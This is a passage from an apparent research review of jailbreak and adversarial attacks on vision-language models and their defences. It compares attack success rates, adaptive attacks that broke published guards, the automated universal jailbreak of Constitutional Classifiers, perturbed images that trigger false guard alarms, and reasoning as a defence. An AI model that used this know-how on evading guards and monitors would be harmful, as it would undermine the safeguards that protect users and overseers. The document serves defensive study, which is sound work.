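|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Oyster, example answers | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Oyster, ORPO | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| RealSafe | not tested | 5.7% |

The stronger Oyster training lowered Qwen3-14B's rate by 20 percentage points, whereas the three original Qwen3 sizes differed by less than 4 points. On the attacks that need the most reasoning, it lowered the rate from 69.0% to 20.6%. The criteria for judging answers come from the Oyster project and could favour its models, but RealSafe did even better on the DeepSeek model. The tests contained no harmless requests, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

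The closest equivalent for VLMs is an experiment by Shayegani and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse nearly all harmful pointing requests without making the model larger. These experiments show that added safety training can greatly affect a given model, but not how much of the difference between models from separate developers comes from safety training.

### Leading models under the same visual attacks

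If capability largely determined vulnerability, leading models of similar ability should perform similarly. Researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere tested five such models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, used three sets of image-and-text attacks:

- VLJailbreakBench: 2,738 difficult prompts that multimodal models had refined through simulated conversations with a target.
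- JailbreakV-28K: 360 prompts that combine images with jailbreak templates originally written for text-only models.
- MM-SafetyBench: all 5,040 image-text pairs.

The guard model Qwen3Guard classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Refusals and harmless answers counted as safe. The table gives the share of safe answers, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the three sets.

| Model | VLJailbreakBench | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
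|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.6% | 86.2% | 89.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.3% | 90.4% | 75.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.7% | 76.0% | 85.3% | 68.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 41.7% | 55.6% | 78.8% | 58.7% |

Differences in general ability are unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than Gemini 3 Pro. On VLJailbreakBench, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 38.4% on Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of 3.74 in log-odds. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, the log-odds of success typically changed by 1.73 for each unit of the capability gap. At that rate, the two models' MMLU-Pro scores would have to differ by 2.16 in log-odds to explain the result. If Gemini scored 85%, GPT-5.2 would need about 98%. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from different, text-only attacks, but such a large difference between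 two leading models is implausible.

The order of the other models is less certain. Qwen3-VL's lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes entirely from JailbreakV-28K, the smallest set. Gemini scores slightly better on the other two, and both models score about 80% if every prompt counts equally. The judge is also from the same model family as Qwen3-VL, which could affect Qwen3-VL's score. Grok 4.1 Fast is built for speed, so it may be less capable than the others.

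GPT-5.2's advantage may not come from safety training alone. Commercial services can add filters around a model, and a developer may have trained on public datasets such as MM-SafetyBench, which dates from 2023. Both are choices by the developer, so they still count against the view that capability explains most of the difference. But training on known attacks might not help against new ones.

Ma and colleagues' visual results don't support their conclusion that all the models became much less safe under attack. On four visual benchmarks without jailbreaks, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.1% safe answers and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 68.0%. Under attack, GPT-5.2 scored higher than it did on those benchmarks, and Grok scored about the same. The two groups of benchmarks contain different requests, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of an attack.

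### Why the visual and text scores are not comparable

In the same report, the models were much less safe under text-only attacks and ranked differently. The share of safe answers was 54.3% for GPT-5.2, 46.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 41.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.4% for Qwen3-VL and 31.4% for Doubao 1.8. A reader comparing these figures with the visual scores might conclude that images make the models safer.

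The text and image results are not directly comparable because the attacks and requests differed. For text, Ma and colleagues tried 30 kinds of attack on 100 requests, and some of the attacks adapted to the model's answers. For images, they used prompts fixed in advance. They left out attacks that repeatedly query the target because generating adversarial images this way was slow and unstable. They expect GPT-5.2 to withstand such attacks too, but there is reason for doubt, because at least one of the 30 text attacks worked on it for 94% of the requests.

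The judge classified 80.8% of GPT-5.2's text answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it labelled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. Such a high share suggests that the judge may have made many errors, although some answers do begin with a refusal and then help anyway.

A fair comparison would send the same instructions in both forms. *MMJailBench* did this and found that typed instructions succeeded more often on average, with large differences between models.

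The kind of attack can also change how models rank in text-only tests. Cisco, the networking company, compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rate was 18.1% for single prompts and 73.4% for conversations. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while for Amazon's Nova Lite it was 35 percentage points lower in conversations. Safety training may therefore protect a model well against one kind of attack and poorly against another, which makes that protection hard to describe with a single number.

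### Whether newer generations are safer

Kang and colleagues' video tests allow a comparison between generations of VLMs at the same size. With four clips and a typed request, attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 64.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. When the request was in the video, the rates were 82.3% and 67.6%. Parameter count can't explain this improvement, but the newer generation may be more capable as well as better trained for safety. The smaller models improved less consistently. With a typed request and only one clip, Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (55.5% against 50.8%).

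OpenAI links its recent progress to safety training. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, it describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions new training techniques for robustness. It bases the comparison on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing by internal and external teams. The statement covers jailbreaks in general, so it doesn't establish that resistance to image attacks improved. In the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in all settings, and the same caution applies to jailbreak tests.

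Text-only results show that newer models are sometimes easier to attack. Wu and colleagues optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and then tried them on commercial models. The success rate rose from 28.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 38.2% on Gemini 3 Pro. On OpenAI's models, it was 28.1% for GPT-4o, 23.4% for GPT-4.1 and 25.5% for GPT-5.1. Zhao and colleagues found a larger increase in their English tests, from 4.0% on OpenAI's o1-preview to 17.2% on the later GPT-5-chat.

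Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models fit the capability view better. In the same transfer test by Wu and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 18.9% on Haiku, the smallest, to 16.1% on Sonnet and 13.7% on Opus, the largest. Comparing models from one developer and generation removes some differences in safety policy, but there are only three models, and their safety training may still have differed.

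### Separating capability from safety investment

Developers that can afford to build the most capable models can usually also afford more safety training and testing. Capability and safety investment may therefore rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them lowers the attack success rate. A simple model shows the problem. Let *C* be capability and *S* be safety investment, and suppose that

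logit(ASR) = *a* − β*C* − γ*S*.

Here β is the protective effect of capability (*C*) and γ that of safety investment (*S*). If *S* rises by δ on average for each unit of *C*, plotting attack success against capability alone gives a slope of −(β + γδ). For example, if capability has no effect (β = 0), γ is 1 and δ is 2, the slope is −2, and capability appears to protect models even though all the protection comes from safety investment. If developers neglected safety while improving other abilities, δ would be negative, and capability would look less protective than it is.

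The case for safety training has a similar weakness. Comparing models of similar ability holds *C* roughly constant, but nobody outside the developers can measure *S* well. Researchers often infer that a model had good safety training from its resistance to attacks. Using that inference to explain the resistance is circular, because any resistant model would then count as evidence for safety training. A sound test needs a separate measure of *S*, such as the number and variety of safety examples or the computation spent on them.

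The two causes may also work together. A more capable model might learn more from the same safety examples, such as by applying a rule to kinds of image that the examples didn't include. Adding a term −θ*CS* to the equation allows for this. If θ is positive, the same safety training reduces the log-odds of success by more on a more capable model, and there is no single answer to which cause matters more. This is also the most important term for joint scaling, because it describes how the strength of a defence changes with capability.

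A controlled experiment could estimate all three effects. Researchers would take at least five sizes of one VLM family, trained on the same visual data but not yet safety-trained, and give each size several amounts of the same safety training, including none. They would compute or adapt attacks separately for each model, so that distance from a source model didn't distort the comparison, and would also test harmless requests of similar difficulty. Comparing sizes with the same safety training would estimate the effect of capability, and comparing amounts of training at the same size would estimate the effect of safety training. If larger models gained more from the same training, θ would be positive.

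Repeating the experiment in several model families would show whether the result depends on one developer's design. Researchers could do this now with open models. Only developers have the versions of the most capable models from before safety training, so they would have to run the experiment themselves or give outside researchers access.

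## Whether defences hold when attackers adapt to them

Most of the defence results so far come from tests against attacks older than the defence. Real attackers can study a defence and revise their attempts based on how the system responds. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to target a particular defence. Defences with nearly perfect scores on fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones, although some commercial systems have become much harder to break.

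### Why a fixed test gives only a lower bound

A defence is only as strong as its resistance to the best attack that someone can find. If *T* is the set of attacks in a test and *B* is the set of all attacks within an attacker's means, then *T* is part of *B*, and

highest ASR over *T* ≤ highest ASR over *B*.

Apart from sampling error, the measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the defended ASR. A rate of 0% means that the tested attacks failed, but others might still work.

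The attack success rate without a defence is also a lower bound, but it is usually closer to the true rate. Attacks enter benchmarks because they work on undefended models, whereas nobody has yet searched for attacks on a new defence. Subtracting the defended rate from the undefended one therefore tends to overstate defence strength. The problem is worse when developers train a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to break with new attacks.

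### What a fair adaptive test requires

A fair test specifies what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its numerical scores and those who see only its answers. They argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as is standard in computer security. In their own test of MELON, a text-only defence that runs a hidden check on the model's behaviour, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

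The attacker also needs enough computing time and enough attempts. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large compute budget because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. How long this takes matters in practice, since a defence that takes weeks to break will stop most people, but it is a separate question. An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker repeats it often enough.

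A test must also measure false alarms, because two guards are comparable only if they block harmless inputs about equally often. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two guard designs. Before the attacks began, they set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Twelve text-only defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published text-only defences, using automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates for the automated attacks.

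| Kind of defence | Number tested | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective prompts | 3 | above 95% on each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | above 90% on three, 71% on one |
| Hidden checks | 2 | 95% on one, every trial on the other |

Two of the protective prompts had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a benchmark. The researchers saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompts, so attackers had hardly needed to change their approach.

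Training on known attacks had failed earlier for image classifiers too. Adversarial training gave those classifiers meaningful protection only when it computed new attacks throughout training, and then only against the type of attack it computed. The same limit probably applies to the robust vision encoders in some VLMs.

These rates don't give a reliable ranking of the defences, because the researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks. Most of the tests used prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model working for someone else. The researchers tested only two of the defences, one protective prompt and one training method, against jailbreaks, and both failed at least 96% of the time. The automated attacker could also see the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally hide.

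Automated attacks can also underestimate how often a defence can be broken. In a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### A trained attacker against four VLM defences

The closest visual equivalent is *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, in which Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write attacks that combine images and text. The model learned from its failures over many requests to an undefended GPT-4o. They then used it on GPT-4o with four different defences. AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1 act on the prompt, while Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard are guard models. The table compares the trained attacker with IDEATOR, an earlier method that revises each attack after a failure but starts over with every request.

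| Defence | IDEATOR | Trained attacker | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20.2 |
| AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% | 4.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% | 6.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% | 13.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% | 14.5 |

The trained attacker still succeeded more often than IDEATOR against every defence, but each defence reduced its success by more than it reduced IDEATOR's, whether measured in percentage points, proportion or log-odds. Cui, Pang and colleagues nevertheless describe its performance under the defences as relatively stable. One likely reason for the larger drop is that it was trained only on the undefended model. The researchers didn't retrain it against any of the defences. An attacker who did might succeed more often, so these rates are lower bounds.

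Success rates for attacks adapted to a defence are still far above what fixed tests suggest. In the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, FigStep succeeded only 1.3% of the time against the same model defended by AdaShield. The two studies use different judges and requests, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The comparison of defences counts only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each defence blocked.

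### How layers of protection combine

Commercial systems often use several defences at once. An input guard checks the request, including any image, before the model answers. The model itself may then refuse. An output guard checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway. A harmful answer reaches the user only if all three layers fail. The layers can also protect one another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which the input guard can block attempts to get around the output guard.

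Suppose the input guard misses 10% of attacks, the model complies with 20% and the output guard misses 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002,

or 0.2%. But the layers may find the same attacks difficult, for example because nobody included a certain kind of image in the training data for any of them. In this invented example, 10% of attacks are unfamiliar in this way. Each layer has the same overall failure rate as before, and failures are independent within each column.

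| | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Input guard misses | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Model complies | 12% | 92% | 20% |
| Output guard misses | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.005% | 61.9% | 6.2% |

The combined failure rate is now 6.2%, about 31 times the figure from simple multiplication. The general formula is

P(all fail) = P(input guard fails) × P(model fails, given that the input guard failed) × P(output guard fails, given that both failed).

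Here the second factor is 78% and the third is 80%, because an attack that gets past the input guard is probably an unfamiliar one. An adaptive attacker who discovers which attacks are unfamiliar will send only those, and the success rate will rise to 62% even though every layer works as it did before.

False alarms add up across layers. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the system wrongly blocks almost 3%. A developer who adds a guard similar to the existing ones may therefore get most of the false alarms of another layer but little of the protection.

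Real guards make correlated errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared several on about 7,000 text exchanges from human attackers. Combining two classifier models trained on the same data improved results only modestly. Combining one of them with a probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal states as input, worked much better. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's, although both were trained on similar data. These attacks were recorded, so the comparison doesn't show how well the combination would withstand an attack tailored to both parts. When Nasr and colleagues stacked several detectors, their adaptive attacks still got through.

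### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a defence that has become harder to break. Developers generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden content. The original system had separate guards for inputs and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that each guard could miss harm that was apparent only when the request and answer were read together, so they built a guard that checks both together. They later added first-stage screening that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

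Anthropic paid outside attackers up to $35,000 for attacks that worked on a set of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts "high-risk" breaks, in which the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
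|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets it to answer all eight questions. The newest system also refused less traffic than the first system in the table, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more. The original paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38%.

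There were too few breaks to rank the newer systems. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Together, the three newer systems had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. This is stronger evidence of progress, but the questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

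A defence that withstands many hours of human attack can still fail against an automated one. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input guard on GPT-5. The only feedback the attack received was whether the system had blocked each input. According to the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the classifiers had previously withstood over 3,700 hours of human attack with only one full break. With some extra prompting, answers obtained past the classifiers scored 68% on average for harmful technical detail, and 80.4% when the researchers took the best of 50 attempts at each question.

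The attack took months to develop and needed hundreds of thousands of queries. OpenAI exempted the accounts involved from its usual bans, which would probably have stopped an ordinary user much earlier. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a guard that judges each exchange separately can't detect repeated probing. Both companies have since added protections against this attack.

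All these published tests of Constitutional Classifiers used text, so they don't show how well a similar guard would recognise harm that depends on an image.

### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The time skilled attackers need to break a system's defences is a rough measure of their strength, but unlike a fixed benchmark, it allows for adaptation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

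Protection was uneven even within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed to break recent models from different companies also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. These times apply only to systems that the developer hosts, because an attacker with access to a model's weights can remove its trained refusals and switch off separate guards.

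In April 2026, the institute took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a think tank in Washington. The technology site The Decoder adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. CNAS reports that the institute needed hours to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, in single exchanges and days to extend the attack to longer tasks.

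The change from seven hours to six doesn't show that safety declined, because the earlier figure was for biology and the later one for hacking, and the institute's own methods had improved in between. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the time needed stays the same. None of the figures is specific to images, so they don't show whether visual attacks would have been quicker.

### Harmless images that trigger a guard

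Attackers can also trigger false alarms in guard models. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, added adversarial perturbations to ordinary photographs so that guard models would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post such images online, and guard models would then block innocent requests from people who used them.

The researchers tested four multimodal guards with realistic requests that they hadn't used to create the images. The guards raised almost no false alarms on the original photographs. They blocked 70% to 81% of requests with slightly altered images and 76% to 86% when the researchers allowed larger changes. The attack could also make a guard report a chosen type of violation, such as violent crime, which might lead a service to penalise the user.

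Creating these images requires the guard's weights, which are public for many open models. An image made for one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time. A service could therefore prevent most of these false alarms by blocking a request only when two different guards flag it, but it would then let through any harmful request that either guard missed. An attacker with both sets of weights might also be able to fool both.

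Simple image processing helped only partly. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, smoothing the images cut the false-alarm rate from 78.4% to 61.4%, and JPEG compression cut it to 71.2%. Shi and colleagues did not design the images to withstand this processing, so these figures too are lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

### What a stricter guard costs

A developer can usually make a guard catch more attacks by lowering its blocking threshold, but this also increases false alarms. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000 of every 10 million requests, and a rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so detectors couldn't have caught them without blocking a lot more legitimate text.

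Anthropic accepted this trade-off with Fable 5. It says the model's safeguards deliberately block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which is wider than for earlier models. The company withdrew the model in June 2026 after reports of a jailbreak led to a US government order restricting access. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that a new classifier was flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

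Greater capability can be a reason for a stricter guard, because a missed attack could do more damage. Anthropic said it kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. The company had reduced false alarms since Fable 5's launch, but they were still more likely than on Claude Opus 5. A more capable model may therefore need a better guard just to keep the same balance between safety and usefulness.

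### Which defences lose most, and whether stronger models help

Protective prompts and training on fixed attacks weakened the most in the text-only tests, where attack success rates rose from almost nothing to above 95%. Separate detectors did slightly better, but the tests differed too much for that small gap to be reliable. The order was different in the VLM results, where the trained attacker succeeded less often against the two prompt-based defences than against the two guard models, though it hadn't been trained against any of them. The most durable protection has come from hosted systems with specialised guards, which their developers keep attacking and repairing.

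A stronger base model doesn't reliably make up for a weak defence. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Davies describes a slight tendency for more capable models to be more robust, but attributes the large improvements to targeted work by developers.

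The VLM study suggests that fixed tests overstate how much better a newer model resists attacks. Without added defences, three sets of fixed attacks succeeded 10% to 13% of the time on GPT-4o and about 4% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The trained attacker succeeded 82.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 79.3% on Gemini 3 Pro, although its training had not included Gemini. In log-odds, the newer model's advantage was about 1.1 on one of the fixed sets and less than 0.2 against the trained attacker.

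When a system has a strong guard, the guard seems to matter more than the model behind it. In its automated attack, the institute used a basic jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, and found this much easier than getting past the guards. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat the classifier's strength as the main factor in the strength of the whole system. A more capable model could even make an unchanged guard less effective, if the model could interpret harmful requests in forms that the guard couldn't.

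Leading models also differ widely under the same test. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four of them to find the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so its result reflects extensive safety work as well as the model's capability.

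No published VLM study appears to have applied the same defence to models of several sizes and adapted the attack to each, so there is no good evidence that a given visual defence holds better on a more capable model.

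## Whether more reasoning protects a model against hostile images

Developers can also use more inference-time compute as a defence by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In text-only tests, longer reasoning has made many attacks much less effective. It has helped far less against perturbed images, except on models whose vision encoder had already been trained to resist them.

### Why longer reasoning might help

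*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) lists what a model needs to behave safely under attack. The model has to tell instructions apart from other data. Safety rules have to exist, and the model has to know them and apply them to each case. Applying them is difficult because attackers look for inputs unlike those in the model's training.

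Extra reasoning should help mainly with applying the rules. A model that reasons first can restate the request, recall the relevant rule and check a planned answer against it, so it has more chances to notice that the rule applies than a model that answers immediately. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to laws and the model to a judge. More time to think may improve the model's decisions, as it may a judge's, but it can't fix a vague rule.

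This section covers the effect of changing only the length of a model's reasoning. Why reasoning-tuned VLMs are often easier to jailbreak is a separate question, because that tuning changes the model itself.

### OpenAI's results on text and images

The OpenAI researchers tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them on the attacks. In one group of text-only tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to steer it towards a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings. In a few cases, the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model with very little compute couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

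On requests for harmful help, more reasoning made known jailbreaks less effective, but an AI attacker that could rewrite the request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The attacker often removed the signs of bad intent, leaving a question with both harmless and harmful uses. The researchers attribute its success to ambiguity, because the judge counted as harmful some answers that the model's own policy may have allowed.

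Forty human testers also needed more attempts per success when the model reasoned more, averaging 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make an individual answer safer. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on answers with the longest 5% of reasoning than on answers with reasoning of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause. They also found a prompt that makes o1-mini more vulnerable by making it reason less.

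A vision version of o1 had to name the main object in each photograph in Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images with adversarial perturbations computed to make other models misidentify that object. More reasoning cut its error rate only from 46% to 39%, a relative reduction of 15%, or 0.29 in log-odds, according to figures quoted in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The perturbations weren't designed for o1, so an attacker with access to its weights could probably have caused more errors.

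### The hypothesis that reasoning depends on training

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra inference compute helps more when the training data better covers the components of the attacked input. A model trained on both instructions and perturbed images may be able to combine what it learned when given a new pairing of the two. If perturbed images are wholly unfamiliar, the model may misread the image at the start and then reason from that mistake.

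One example shows how this could happen. Three VLMs described a perturbed photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the subject from each description without seeing the image. LLaVA-1.5 described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust VLM described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but the right one with more.

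### Adversarial training of a vision encoder

For adversarial training of a complete VLM, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *p*, *y*) ], with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

Here *x* is the image, *p* the prompt, *y* the correct answer and θ the model's weights. The loss *L* is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and training repeats both steps many times.

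A cheaper method called FARE trains only the vision encoder. It needs no correct answers, because its aim is to give a perturbed image nearly the same representation that the original encoder gave the clean one. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original, the objective is

min over φ of E[ max over δ of ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖² ].

Developers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. As with image classifiers, the protection may cover only the changes simulated in training, which here are changes of up to ε per pixel.

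McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5 that differ in how much adversarial training they received.

| Model | Adversarial training | Average score under attack | Accuracy on VQAv2 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 1.0 | 0.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light, encoder only | 20.1 | 23.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive, encoder and visual instruction training | 61.5 | 61.0% |

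The averages combine accuracy on two question-answering tests with scores on two captioning tests. The captioning scores aren't percentages, but McDonald and colleagues treat the averages as percentages. The last column gives accuracy on one of the question-answering tests.

### Whether a security instruction helps

The researchers then tested whether a security instruction could protect each model. They showed the models an image containing text meant to make them end their answer with an insult, and perturbed the image to make the insult more likely. The instruction told the model to describe the image without letting the text influence it. The table gives the attacker's loss late in the attack. A higher loss means the model assigns the insult a lower probability.

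| Model | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model, and that result depends on an unusual feature of the test. The researchers wrote the start of each answer themselves, and it correctly described the image, so the model could obey the instruction just by stopping there. Without this prewritten start, the instruction added no protection on any of the three models. When random words replaced the description, the instruction raised the loss on Delta2 only from 11.3 to 12.3. Each condition had just two runs.

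In a second experiment, the model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object while an attacker tried to force a wrong answer. The researchers told the model to trust the accompanying text over the image, and repeated a sentence containing the correct answer up to five times as a crude way to use more compute. The table gives the average number of optimisation steps the attacker needed.

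| Model and size of pixel changes | No reminder | One reminder | Five reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, large | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5, large | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5, large | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, smaller | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5, smaller | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

With the smaller image changes, the attack on Delta2 never succeeded within the limit. Against FARE-LLaVA, five reminders made the attack take 8.4 more steps when the changes were smaller and 2.5 more when they were large. This fits the hypothesis, because the smaller changes are closer to those FARE-LLaVA was trained on. However, a real defender wouldn't know the correct answer, so couldn't put it in the prompt. The experiment shows that robust models follow text better under attack, but it involves no written reasoning.

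### Tests with written reasoning

McDonald and colleagues used Attack-Bard again to test written reasoning. They asked the three models to choose the right label from 30 options. The table gives the models' accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Model | Clean images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
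| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On perturbed images, reasoning removed 10% of LLaVA's errors, 22% of FARE-LLaVA's and 29% of Delta2's. The models rank in the same order if the gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. McDonald and colleagues stress that the gain was statistically significant only for the two robust models, FARE-LLaVA and Delta2, but they used a 1% threshold, and LLaVA's gain would be significant at the usual 5% (*p* = 0.042). With only 200 images, the 4.5-point difference between LLaVA's gain and Delta2's could easily be due to chance.

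Much larger models without adversarial training gained little from reasoning. It raised accuracy on perturbed images from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But both labelled about 60% of the clean images correctly without reasoning, which suggests that size and general visual ability don't replace adversarial training.

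The cleanest test used a 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5 that its developers had trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to its vision encoder to make it more robust, then compared this version with the original, having both reason for set lengths of up to thousands of tokens. Over 30 runs, longer reasoning significantly improved accuracy on perturbed images only for the version with the robust encoder. In one example, a photograph of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the robust version's reasoning and four times in that of the original, which concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

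### How one defence can raise the value of another

The InternVL test is direct evidence that one defence can make another more effective, because both versions had the same language model and the same training in reasoning. If *A* is accuracy on perturbed images, the effect of the encoder on the value of reasoning is

[*A*(robust, long) − *A*(robust, short)] − [*A*(original, long) − *A*(original, short)].

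The result is zero if the gains from the two defences simply add up, and positive if a robust encoder increases the gain from reasoning. Tested only on the original model, reasoning would have looked like a poor defence.

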